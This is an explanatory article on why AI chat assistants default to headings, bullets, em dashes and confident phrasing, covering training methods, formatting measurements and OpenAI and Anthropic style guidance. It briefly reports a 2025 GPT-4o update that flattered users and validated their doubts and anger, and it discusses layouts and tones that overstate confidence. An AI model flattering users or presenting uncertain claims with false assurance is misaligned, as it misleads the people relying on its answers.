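# Style defaults in AI assistants: why chat models format as they do, and what it does to readers' judgement

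## What style defaults are and how assistants are trained

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions and carry out written requests in conversation. Their answers tend to have a recognisable style, with headings, bullet points, bold text and a polished, confident tone, often without the user asking for it. A style default is the formatting, length and tone that a model uses when nobody has specified any. Style defaults matter because they may make an answer seem better or worse than it is.

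Take the question of whether to keep bread in the fridge. An assistant might answer in two plain paragraphs:

> It's usually better not to keep bread in the fridge. It goes stale faster there than on the counter, because its starch hardens into crystals more quickly in the cold, though the fridge does slow down mould. If you will finish the loaf in a few days, you can keep it on the counter in a paper bag or a bread box. If it has to last longer, you can slice and freeze it, then toast the slices as you need them.

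Or it might give the same answer like this:

> #### Should you keep bread in the fridge?
>
> - **Fridge:** Bread usually shouldn't go here. It goes stale faster than on the counter because its starch crystallises more quickly in the cold, although the fridge does slow down mould.
> - **Counter:** This is best, with the loaf in a paper bag or a bread box, if you will finish it in a few days.
> - **Freezer:** This is best if the loaf has to last longer. You can slice it first and toast the slices as you need them.

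Both versions give the same facts, reason and advice. The bulleted version adds a title and three labels, so a reader who only wants to know about freezing can find that line quickly. But it makes the advice slightly less clear, because it presents the fridge, counter and freezer as equal options when the advice is mostly to avoid one of them. The two "if" sentences in the prose explain that the choice depends on how fast the household eats bread.

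Formatting here means visible structure (headers, lists, bold text, tables, emoji) as distinct from wording. Assistants produce it by writing markdown, a plain-text notation in which a hash mark at the start of a line makes a heading and two asterisks on each side of a word make it bold. The chat interface turns these marks into visible formatting. John Gruber published markdown in 2004, with help from Aaron Swartz, for people who write for the web. It has since become the dominant way to format structured text online, according to *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026).

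Style is how an answer presents its content, through formatting, length and tone. Substance is what the answer claims or advises, and whether that is right. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) relies on this division. It applies style control, an adjustment for length and markdown, to the rankings of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers. The division is imperfect because formatting can be useful in itself. Numbered steps in a recipe show the order, and a table of three phones by price and weight makes them easier to compare than a paragraph would. Length is even harder to separate from substance, since a longer answer usually contains more. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train assistants, argues that style is "intertwined with what the information is". An experimenter who removes an answer's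 structure may therefore also make it less useful.

### From predicting text to answering questions

An assistant begins as a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Developers train it on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and code to predict each token from the ones before. Lambert illustrates the result in *Lecture 1* of the course that goes with his book, using an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a web page might. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on Llama 3.1, names Bush in a complete sentence, adds the dates of his two terms and stops.

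Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the classic method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, where they used it to make the assistant InstructGPT from OpenAI's base model GPT-3.

A team of about 40 contractors first wrote good responses to some 13,000 prompts, and the model was trained to reproduce them. As before, training raises the probability of each token in the example answer, given the prompt and the tokens so far. Hash marks and asterisks are tokens too, so a model trained on bulleted examples learns the bullets along with the facts. Contractors no longer write all of the examples. OpenAI describes its own as "written by humans or existing models" in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and Tülu 3 learned from about a million examples, which Lambert reports came mostly from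 other models such as GPT-4o. A formatting habit can therefore pass from an older assistant to a newer one without anyone choosing it.

The next step is to collect preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, each with a label for the one that a person or a model preferred. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine answers at a time for 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The preferred answer may be wrong because, as Lambert points out, it only has to be better than the alternatives shown. The label also doesn't record why the answer was preferred. In one of Lambert's examples, one answer explains the blue sky by Rayleigh scattering and the other talks vaguely about light and "the atmosphere and stuff". The preferred answer there plainly has more substance, but a preference between the two bread answers would be recorded in the same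 form.

A reward model then learns to predict these choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into a probability of winning:

P(A beats B) = σ(score A − score B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Equal scores give 50%. If A scores 0.3 higher than B, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3)), or about 57%. The formula can also be used to work out score differences from raters' choices. If raters choose the bulleted version in 57 of 100 comparisons where nothing else differs, a reward model that fits their choices will score bullets about 0.3 higher, and the next stage of training can turn that small difference into a strong habit. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer would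 leave them unchanged, and a score by itself doesn't measure quality.

Training fits the scores by minimising −log σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the other), averaged over all pairs. If A scores 0.3 higher than B, this penalty is about 0.55 when the labeller preferred A and about 0.85 when the labeller preferred B, so wrong predictions change the scores more. Perfect prediction is impossible because people disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Their reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on with 72% accuracy, and the choices of other labellers with 70%. The scores are closer to an average taste than to any one person's.

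The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This alone would train the model to produce whatever the reward model overrates, so developers add a penalty for drifting away from the model trained on the example answers. The algorithm then maximises the average reward minus β times a measure of the drift, and a larger β keeps the model closer to that starting point. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the preference pairs.

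Ouyang and colleagues report that labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. Better presentation alone cannot explain this preference, because InstructGPT models also followed instructions more reliably and invented information about half as often (21% against 41%) on tasks such as summarising a given text.

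Lambert prints two answers to a question about what reinforcement learning from human feedback is, both from 70-billion-parameter versions of Tülu 3. The version trained only on example answers wrote four paragraphs of prose. After training with a variant of DPO designed to limit length, the model wrote a short introduction, five numbered points with bold labels, a bulleted list of applications, a numbered list of challenges and a closing paragraph. Lambert judges the information similar, though the later answer adds inverse reinforcement learning and the risk of misuse. The pair shows that preference training can add structure, but not how much raters would prefer an answer for its structure alone.

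Training has grown more complicated since 2022. Developers now add training with verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical result or runs the tests on a piece of code. These checks give a bulleted solution the same reward as a plain one. According to Lambert, some recent models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, also go through a final step that merges the skills of nine or more specialist models into one. Developers still use preference training, but the preferences come increasingly from AI judges, which are language models prompted to choose the better of two answers. Lambert notes that the mix of human and AI preferences behind the latest assistants is unknown, and the leading companies have not published their training methods in full.

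### Where the habit could come from

A model could acquire a tendency to use formatting at any stage of this process, starting with the training text. Freeburg argues that base models learn a habit of structuring text from markdown, the native format of GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that supply much of the well-organised text in training collections. Nobody has published the share of markdown in those collections, so the argument relies on indirect evidence. Freeburg found 28 markdown features in ten samples from a small base model, Llama 3.1 8B, before any post-training. The sample is small, and because the model dates from 2024, its training text may already have included chatbot answers.

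Style defaults may also come from the example answers used in training. *LIMA*, a 2023 paper that Lambert quotes, argued that models learn almost all their knowledge from the initial training text, and that later training teaches them which formats to use with users. If so, whoever writes the example answers sets much of the model's style.

Raters' tastes may also shape these defaults. Lambert suggests that longer answers feel more thorough, and even more trustworthy, to people who evaluate them quickly. Freeburg adds that raters come disproportionately from technical and educated groups who like structured prose, but offers no survey of them. Of the 19 InstructGPT labellers who answered a questionnaire, 17 had a university degree, which partly supports this claim. But the guidance that Ouyang and colleagues printed from their final evaluations asked for clear language and warned against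 overly long or rambling answers. It gave no rule on headings or lists, so labellers had to use their own judgement on those.

AI judges may have stylistic preferences of their own. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a 2025 paper, compared such judges' preferences with more concrete measures of performance and found no correlation. It is hard to say how far these preferences are a separate cause of style defaults, since AI judges are trained on human text and preference data and may be reproducing human raters' preferences.

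Finally, developers may want their assistants to write this way. They choose the examples, write the instructions for raters and decide what to reward. OpenAI lists agreement with its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, among the signals it uses in reinforcement learning. Anthropic's similar document, *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, states that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". These are the companies' own accounts of their methods, and they concern behaviour in general, so they don't establish whether a sentence about bullet points has the same effect.

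Several of these explanations can be true at once. In Freeburg's account, the tendency comes from the training text and post-training amplifies or suppresses it, which would explain why models that learned from similar text can have different habits.

### Seeming good, being understood and being trusted

Discussions of style often fail to separate three effects on the reader. One is perceived quality, or how good an answer seems to the person rating it. Votes and ratings measure it, and reward models predict it. It can differ from accuracy. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws, and found a worrying bias in how they rated factual errors. Perceived quality can also mislead developers. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o after small-scale tests suggested that users liked it, then began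 withdrawing it three days later because it flattered people and validated their doubts and anger. The problem was the model's tone and agreement rather than its formatting, but the tests had measured whether users liked the update, which was a poor guide to its quality.

Comprehension is what a reader understands and remembers from an answer. Experimenters can measure it by asking questions about the content or by timing how long readers take to find a particular fact. Comprehension can differ from how highly readers rate an answer. For example, a reader may rate a bulleted answer highly but miss how its points connect.

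User calibration is how closely a reader's confidence in answers matches how often those answers are right. If the bread answer had wrongly claimed that the fridge keeps a loaf soft, a reader might prefer the bulleted version, understand it fully and become more confident in the false claim. Measuring calibration requires more than one answer, though, and greater trust can sometimes improve it. Someone who feels 90% sure of answers that are right 70% of the time is already overconfident, so a style that raises their confidence to 95% does harm. Raising a reader's confidence in the same answers from 50% to 65% would bring it closer to the answers' actual accuracy.

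## How much assistants format, measured in their outputs

Researchers can measure a style default by giving a model many prompts that don't mention style and counting features in its answers. Some record only whether an answer contains a feature, while others divide the number of features by the number of words. The bulleted answer about bread has one heading, three bullets and three bold labels in 85 words, or about 80 features per 1,000 words. A long essay with a heading every few paragraphs would have a far lower rate, so it is hard to compare rates between short answers and essays.

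### Headers, lists and bold text

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) recorded whether answers contained headers, lists and bold or italic text. They took 279 open-ended questions, such as "Is being a game QA tester a good job?", removed any requests about style or format, and collected at least 30 answers to each from each of 18 models. Then they measured how often two answers differed in formatting, such as when only one used a header.

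Two answers from the same model to the same question differed in whether they had headers 8% of the time. For answers from different models to the same question, the figure was 40%, not far below the 51% for pairs picked at random across all models and questions. Whether an answer has a header therefore depends heavily on which model wrote it. Whether it has a list depends more on the question. Answers differed in whether they had lists 7% of the time when the model and question were the same, 16% when only the question was the same, and 37% for random pairs.

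The random pairs also give a rough estimate of how common headers were. If a share p of all answers has a header, the probability that only one of two random answers has one is 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 50% when p is one half. The 51% figure therefore implies that roughly half of the answers had a header. For lists, 37% fits a share of either about 76% or about 24%, and the formula doesn't determine which.

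Fifteen of the models came from five families with a release in each year from 2024 to 2026. Over that period, differences between families in their use of lists fell by 40%, differences in their use of headers showed no clear change, and differences in length grew by 32%. These figures measure how alike the families are, so they don't show whether lists became more or less common. The models were small or lightweight because the method needs many answers, and Qiu and colleagues warn that larger commercial systems may behave differently.

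Freeburg tested some of those larger systems in early 2026, asking twelve models from five companies to "Write a 1000-word essay" on each of ten everyday topics. The models received no system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation to direct the model. Freeburg kept one count for headings, bullet points, numbered lists and bold text, and another for em dashes, then ran the same prompts with an added instruction to write flowing prose without markdown. The table gives the counts per 1,000 words for seven of the models.

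| Model | Formatting features | Em dashes | Em dashes when told to avoid markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.27 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.00 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.15 | 8.29 | 1.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.96 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.47 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GPT-4.1 used about six formatting features per essay, while the newer GPT-5.4 used none. Claude Opus 4.6 also used far fewer than the older Claude Sonnet 4, although Opus is a larger class of model, so age may not be the only reason. A company's reputation for formatting can go out of date. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), AI judges described ChatGPT's formatting as complex and Claude's as minimal, but in Freeburg's essays Claude Sonnet 4 formatted about as much as GPT-4.1.

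People also normally write essays in paragraphs, so a model that adds no headings to an essay may still add them to a chat answer. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for comparing models' styles, includes several models' answers to a question about what HTTP stands for. GPT-5.5 answered very briefly, while the Claude and Mistral models used more bold text and emoji. This is a single example, but it shows that models can differ visibly even when a question can be answered in a few words.

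### Em dashes and the markdown theory

Many readers treat the em dash, or long dash, as a sign of AI writing. Freeburg argues that it is "markdown leaking into prose". In markdown, a hyphen can start a list item and three hyphens can draw a line across the page, so a model trained on markdown may learn to use dashes wherever a thought ends. An instruction to avoid markdown then removes the headings and bullets but leaves the em dash, because it is also ordinary punctuation.

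With the added instruction, eleven of the twelve models produced no formatting, and Claude Haiku 3.5 kept a little. The effect on em dashes varied much more. They fell by 98% in Claude Opus 4.6 but by only 14% in GPT-4.1. Freeburg then told four models explicitly not to use em dashes. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 used none, but GPT-4.1 still produced 3.86 per 1,000 words and DeepSeek V3 1.57.

These results show that the habit is strong in some models, but they are weak evidence that it comes from markdown. An instruction about headers and lists gives a model little reason to change its punctuation, and a model would be just as likely to keep using em dashes after an explicit ban if the habit came from somewhere else. Freeburg accepts that two other sources may also contribute: nineteenth-century books in the training data, and raters who think em dashes sound educated. Freeburg objects that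 raters' preferences can't explain why em dashes survive when other marks of educated prose, such as semicolons, don't, but the experiment didn't count semicolons.

The counts also fit the theory poorly. Claude Opus 4.6 used many em dashes and little formatting. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had no post-training to suppress the habit, used plenty of formatting but only 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words. That is well below the average of 3.23 that Freeburg found in eight published essays by human writers. As Freeburg acknowledges, the theory is hard to refute because it can explain a high rate by saying post-training amplified the habit and a low rate by saying post-training suppressed it.

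The human essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12 em dashes per 1,000 words, so even GPT-4.1's rate is within the range of human writing. The em dash is therefore poor evidence of who wrote any single text, though it may be more informative across large collections. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) reports a rise in em dash use in medical preprints, and *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) reports one in US Congress press releases between 2021 and 2025. The timing suggests that AI had some influence, but people who picked up the habit from AI text would also raise the count.

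### Base models and their trained versions

In Freeburg's comparison of the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the base model used more formatting than the instruct version, which has had post-training. The base model produced 28 formatting features in ten essays totalling 8,186 words, or about 3.4 per 1,000 words. On the same topics, the instruct version produced 5 in 9,241 words, or about 0.5 per 1,000. This contradicts the assumption that base models write plainly and post-training adds the formatting.

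One clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that post-training always adds formatting, but not to show that post-training usually removes it. The size of this difference is also very uncertain. The features may cluster, since one essay with a long bulleted list could supply many of the 28. The instruct model's rate also varied between tests, reaching 1.91 per 1,000 words in the twelve-model comparison. That is more than three times its rate in this one, though still below the base model's. A base model may also continue an essay prompt as a web page, with headings that belong to the page rather than to an answer.

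Other evidence suggests that the direction depends on the training. The larger Tülu 3 model described earlier, which also began as a Llama 3.1 base model, moved from paragraphs to numbered points during preference training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes overly stylised output as a well-known result of post-training. In *Creative Priming* (2026), which compares training methods meant to make answers more varied, the share of answers with bold text ranged from 0.5% to 88%. One method removed nearly all formatting, while another doubled the use of lists.

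Post-training can also change how a model builds a list. In *ListQA* (2026), Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran tested models on 9,045 factual questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items. Some questions called for a flat list of names, and others for sub-bullets with details under each name. Because the prompts asked for lists, the test doesn't measure how often models choose lists on their own. For three models, the researchers compared the base version with the instruction-tuned version, which is trained to follow requests. The table gives the share of answers with each result.

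| Model | Version | Correct format | Some items with sub-bullets, some without | Fewer than three items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Base | 43.6% | 15.6% | 3.6% |
| | Tuned | 53.9% | 0.7% | 29.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | Base | 37.7% | 34.0% | 6.3% |
| | Tuned | 55.4% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | Base | 42.5% | 18.6% | 10.2% |
| | Tuned | 49.8% | 3.5% | 20.2% |

The tuned models built more consistent lists, but they more often stopped too early. Only the base models' prompts included worked examples before each question, because a base model might not do the task as intended without them. The examples may account for some of the difference. The base models could clearly produce lists, though, and their main weakness was consistency.

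Some tuned models also tended to produce one kind of list. Qwen 3 Next 80B-A3B used the right format for 85% of the questions that needed sub-bullets but for only 8% of those that needed a flat list. It seems to have added sub-bullets almost regardless of the question. Ministral 3 3B showed the opposite pattern, with 2% for sub-bullets and 76% for flat lists.

Qiu and colleagues followed two assistants, OLMo 3 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, through each stage of post-training. Many of the differences between them became pronounced when the models learned from example answers. Preference training and the later stages then made them differ more in whether they used headers and less in how densely they used lists.

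### "Not X but Y"

Wording can be a style default too. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, counted a pattern in which a writer rejects one description and replaces it with a grander one, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Classical rhetoric calls this kind of self-correction epanorthosis. Boggia asked three sizes of Claude for short English texts in several genres, without mentioning the pattern, and compared how often it appeared per 10,000 words in those texts and in human ones.

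| Genre | Human | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entries | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 |
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 |

Claude used the figure about twice as often as people did in speeches and about a sixth as often in informal answers. Of the seven differences tested, only these two were statistically significant at the usual threshold, and neither would be after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The human speeches, essays and fiction date from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, so some of the gaps may reflect changes in English since then.

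The counting program may also be inaccurate. When people checked a similar program for Italian, 82% of the cases it found in AI text were genuine, but only 17% of those in human text were. Most of the false matches were ordinary uses of "but". If the English program made mistakes at the same rates, the figures for informal answers would fall to about 1.4 for people and 1.1 for Claude, and the gap would almost disappear. The gap in speeches would become much wider, with about 2.5 for people and 27 for Claude.

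Boggia also tried to reduce the pattern in Italian. A one-line instruction to write affirmatively cut Claude's rate in speeches and essays by about 70%, to roughly the human level. Boggia then trained a small add-on for another model, Qwen2.5-7B. Training on preference pairs raised the rate slightly, from 60 to 69, while training on plainly worded example answers cut it from 75 to 2, well below the human rate of about 12 to 14. Boggia argues that models should match human writers in each genre, because the pattern is sometimes useful. At three-quarters strength, the add-on brought essays to 12.3 but removed the pattern from speeches entirely. These were small tests, and Boggia checked only informally whether the changes affected the content.

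### What counting can't show

Counts can't establish where a habit came from. Companies' models differ in training text, example answers, raters and reward models, so any of these could explain a gap between two models. Boggia suspects that promotional web text and raters who like confident phrasing are the causes, but tested no base models and accepts that the counts can't settle the question. Comparing a model before and after one stage of training is more informative, but few companies release the versions needed.

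It is also hard to say how much formatting is too much. Freeburg's human essays provide a baseline for em dashes but not for headings or lists, and published essays are a poor guide to how a knowledgeable person would answer a question in a chat. Even a good human baseline would show only whether assistants format more or less than people do, and the difference could be an improvement.

Formatting counts also don't measure an answer's quality. One ListQA question asks which Academy Awards the film *All Quiet on the Western Front* had won by 2024. Qwen 3.5 4B produced a correctly formatted list in which every award was wrong. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B named all four correct awards and one false one, but failed the format test because it added sub-bullets.

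## What developers ask for in specifications, system prompts and settings

Developers' own documents are better evidence of whether they wanted headings and bullets than counts of how often their models use them. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish descriptions of how their models should behave, and Anthropic also publishes system prompts from its chat apps. These documents show that style defaults are partly a choice, and that both companies have changed their minds about formatting since 2024.

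### OpenAI's Model Spec

The first draft of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) made markdown an explicit default through a setting called "interactive", which was on unless a developer turned it off. With the setting on, the assistant would also use "a chatty style with clarifying questions". With it off, the assistant would use minimal formatting and return only what the developer had asked for. For example, an assistant asked for Python code would put it in a formatted block with the setting on, but with it off would return bare code that a program could run. More specific instructions could override both defaults.

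OpenAI intended the draft as guidelines for researchers and data labellers creating training data. Labellers who follow such guidelines may prefer a markdown answer regardless of their own taste. OpenAI hadn't yet used the draft this way, though it had based parts of it on its earlier training guidelines. It didn't say which parts, so the draft doesn't show that OpenAI ever told labellers to favour markdown.

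OpenAI asked for thorough, detailed answers without redundant text. It also wanted the assistant to express uncertainty, and ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. How sure the assistant should be before it drops a hedge depends on how much better each outcome is than the next, which OpenAI didn't specify. If dropping the hedge from a wrong answer does four times as much harm as dropping it from a right answer does good, the assistant should be more than 80% sure. If the harm and the benefit are equal, anything above 50% is enough.

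By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) had removed the interactive setting from the Model Spec. A section called "Use appropriate style" kept markdown as the usual notation but made the amount of structure depend on the task. OpenAI recommended prose for quick questions and casual chat, and headings, lists or tables for work such as technical documents and side-by-side comparisons. The earlier bread question would probably call for prose under this guidance. OpenAI also still asked the model to be thorough but efficient and to express uncertainty.

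The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gave each instruction a level of authority. The lowest level consists of guidelines, which context can override without an explicit request. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) places tone and style at this level, so the model should use fewer bullet points when the context calls for it, even if the user doesn't mention them. But a developer's instructions outrank a user's. If a company builds an app on an OpenAI model and requires bulleted answers, the model should keep the bullets even when a user asks for paragraphs.

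According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company expanded the style section in September 2025 with more principles and examples for the default personality. The August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", clarified how to handle false premises, and removed outdated guidance for models that don't reason before they answer. OpenAI listed no major change to formatting. The additions mostly concern what an assistant should admit it can't do or doesn't know.

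OpenAI has also started to treat heavy formatting as a fault. In May 2026 it updated GPT-5.5 Instant, a model in ChatGPT, to give "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses". Two months earlier, it had updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing", and then to cut teasers such as "You'll never believe…". OpenAI's notes on these updates describe the intended improvements but don't include before-and-after counts.

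### Anthropic's system prompts

Anthropic's published prompts changed in the other direction, from a near-ban on lists to a more permissive rule. These prompts apply to Claude's website and mobile apps, but not to the API, which developers use to build other products on the model. The models wrote Freeburg's essays without a system prompt, so the essays show what Claude did without these corrections.

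In 2025, Anthropic's *System Prompts* included instructions to write reports, documents and explanations in prose without bullets or numbered lists, unless the user asked for a list or ranking, and to use "the minimum formatting appropriate to make the response clear and readable". Anthropic kept both rules in its April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, along with a rule against emoji unless the user had asked for them or just used one.

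The April prompt was inconsistent about lists. One sentence ruled them out in reports, while another allowed them when the content had several parts and a list was "essential". A report comparing four pension schemes could fall under either rule.

Drew Breunig, who writes about system prompts, compared two later versions in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026). The prompt for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, still had the ban. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, dropped it. Lists no longer had to be essential. Claude could use them when asked, or when the content had enough parts that they would "help with clarity". Anthropic still asked for minimum formatting and told Claude to honour any explicit request to leave out headings, bullets or bold text.

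The newest of these prompts, in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dates from 9 November. It has the same permission to use lists but omits the ban and the line about minimum formatting, which Anthropic had already dropped from the July version.

| Prompt | When Claude may use lists | Asks for minimum formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, April 2026 | On request, or when essential, with a separate ban in reports and explanations | Yes |
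| Fable 5, June 2026 | On request, or when essential, with a separate ban in reports and explanations | Yes |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | On request, or when they help with clarity | No |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | On request, or when they help with clarity, but not in refusals or personal chats | Yes |
| Opus 5, November 2026 | On request, or when they help with clarity | No |

Anthropic occasionally gives reasons for its formatting instructions. The Fable 5.1 prompt rules out formatting in friendly, personal or emotional chats because formatting makes a conversation feel more formal and professional. It also rules out bullets when Claude declines a request, because the extra care of writing in sentences "helps soften the blow". Anthropic cites no evidence for either effect, but evidently believes formatting changes how an answer comes across even when the content is the same.

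The style instructions for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 don't include the emoji rule. Over the same period, Anthropic added more rules about wording. In both prompts it told Claude to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", saying that such words sound insincere. In the October version for Opus 5, it added an instruction to write plainly, "the way a knowledgeable person would talk". That instruction covered several habits that Freeburg and Boggia had counted, including asides between em dashes and the "not X, but Y" pattern.

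Anthropic has also changed its requests about length. In 2025, it asked for concise answers to very simple questions and thorough answers to complex ones. In the prompts for Opus 4.7, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, it asks for concise answers in general, with brief disclaimers. In the Opus 5 prompt, it also asks Claude to admit when it isn't sure that something it recalls is true. Claude can do both by stating an important doubt once and clearly, but a model could also keep its disclaimers brief by leaving the doubt out.

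### Why a developer corrects its own model

Anthropic trains Claude, yet it also has to tell Claude not to use bullet points. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison writes that a system prompt often amounts to a list of things the model used to do before it was told not to. On this reading, the ban on lists is evidence that Claude used more of them than Anthropic wanted.

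The ban is also evidence against the simplest explanation for bullets, that assistants use them because their developers want them to. For at least several months, Anthropic was asking for fewer lists than its model would apparently have produced otherwise. Training may have unintentionally rewarded lists, through example answers or raters' preferences, or it may have failed to remove a habit from the base model, but the prompt doesn't show which.

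Another, less troubling explanation is that a company may train one model for several products and use prompts to adapt it to each. Structured answers may suit a developer's documentation tool but feel stiff in a chat app, and a prompt lets Anthropic change the app's answers without affecting the tool's.

Prompts are also quick to change. Breunig calls the rule about "honestly" a "hot fix", a fast repair to a product already in use. He suspects the habit was hard to train out of Fable 5.1, or that someone reported it too late. OpenAI has made similar repairs, such as changing the system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant in January 2026 to make its default personality more conversational.

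Breunig argues that the ban on bullets is partly why Fable 5 and Opus 5 pack short, bullet-like points into dense paragraphs. The bread example shows how this could happen. If a model only removed the bullets and labels from the list version, it would leave three separate notes, without the reasoning that connects them in the prose version.

This account is plausible for Fable 5, whose prompt had the ban, but it doesn't explain Opus 5 well, because Anthropic's July prompt for that model explicitly allowed lists where they helped. If Opus 5 had the same fault, the cause was more likely its training or another instruction, such as the request to be brief. Breunig judged from experience with the models and didn't test them with and without the ban.

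The removal of a rule is equally hard to interpret. Anthropic may have fixed the habit in training, decided that lists were useful after all, or found that the rule did more harm than good. In The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Tariq Shihipar of Anthropic said that newer models work better with shorter prompts and that examples tend to constrain them. He was talking about a coding tool, but the same reasoning could also explain why Anthropic replaced several paragraphs on lists with a sentence or two in the chat app.

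The published prompts aren't complete either. Willison (2026), *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, describes asking Fable 5.1 about a tool that its published prompt didn't mention. The model gave detailed rules for the tool and attributed them to a separate block of instructions that Anthropic adds when certain features are on. A model's account of its own instructions can be wrong, but the detail suggests that the block exists. Other unpublished blocks could contain rules on style.

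### When a style would count as dishonest

Both companies have standards that a style could violate, though neither treats bullet points as dishonest in themselves. Anthropic's January 2026 version of *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude never to try to create a false impression, whether through false statements, deceptive framing, selective emphasis or misleading implication. It also asks Claude to avoid expressing a belief with more or less confidence than it has.

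OpenAI's standards are similar. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI said that by default the assistant should not mislead users by making false statements or deliberately withholding facts that would materially change their understanding. It also barred the assistant from steering users towards an agenda of its own, including through selective emphasis. OpenAI addressed balance more directly in the 2024 draft. When several views exist, it wanted the assistant to explain how much support each one has and give each attention in proportion to that support.

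Suppose someone asks how to treat back pain, and an assistant lists four treatments in identical bullets with bold labels. One has strong evidence behind it and the other three have very little. Every sentence may be true, but the layout makes the four look equally well supported. The answer would fall short of the 2024 standard on attention, though it would probably not count as deception under the constitution. The constitution forbids *trying* to create a false impression, and a model that lists things out of habit isn't obviously trying to create one.

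Tone is a clearer case. Anthropic's standard on confidence doesn't depend on an intention to mislead, so a polished, assured answer violates it whenever the model has good reason to be unsure. But it's hard to tell how sure a model is, since its wording is only one sign of that.

According to OpenAI, a casual message is enough to change the assistant's tone, but only an explicit instruction can override its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity. If a user asks for something "short and punchy", the assistant can drop the headings and the introduction, but it should keep the warning that the main figure is uncertain. These are the companies' standards for their models, and it takes experiments to find out whether formatting and tone do mislead readers.

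### Settings for users, and Google's documents

Users can change some defaults themselves. According to OpenAI, the Personalization menu in ChatGPT's settings lets users choose a base style and tone and adjust characteristics such as warmth and emoji use. They can also set headers and lists to more, less or the default. Claude's users can save preferences on tone and formatting, or choose a writing style through a separate feature. Anthropic mentions both options in its prompts so that Claude can suggest them.

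These settings make it easier for users to get a different style without asking for it in every chat. But "less" is relative to a default that OpenAI keeps changing. A user who asked for fewer lists in April 2026 may have wanted something close to what GPT-5.5 Instant produced by default after its May update. Researchers can also learn little from the settings about what users in general want unless the companies publish how many people use them and what they choose.

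Google publishes less about its assistant's style. In April, Willison (2026) described Anthropic as the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts for its chat products, which would mean that Google had not published the prompt for its Gemini app. Google's policy guidelines for the app mainly concern harmful content. Its developer guide to Gemini 3, a model from late 2025, is closer to a statement of style. In it, Google described direct and relatively brief answers as the default, and told developers to ask explicitly if they wanted a chattier style. This advice covers only one model and is far less detailed than the Model Spec or Anthropic's prompts.

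### From documents to training

A specification affects users only if models follow it. Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested this for OpenAI in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, using 596 short conversations that covered 225 provisions. In one, a developer tells the model to answer only with a single haiku, and the user then asks for three to choose from. The model passes if it writes one haiku and nothing else.

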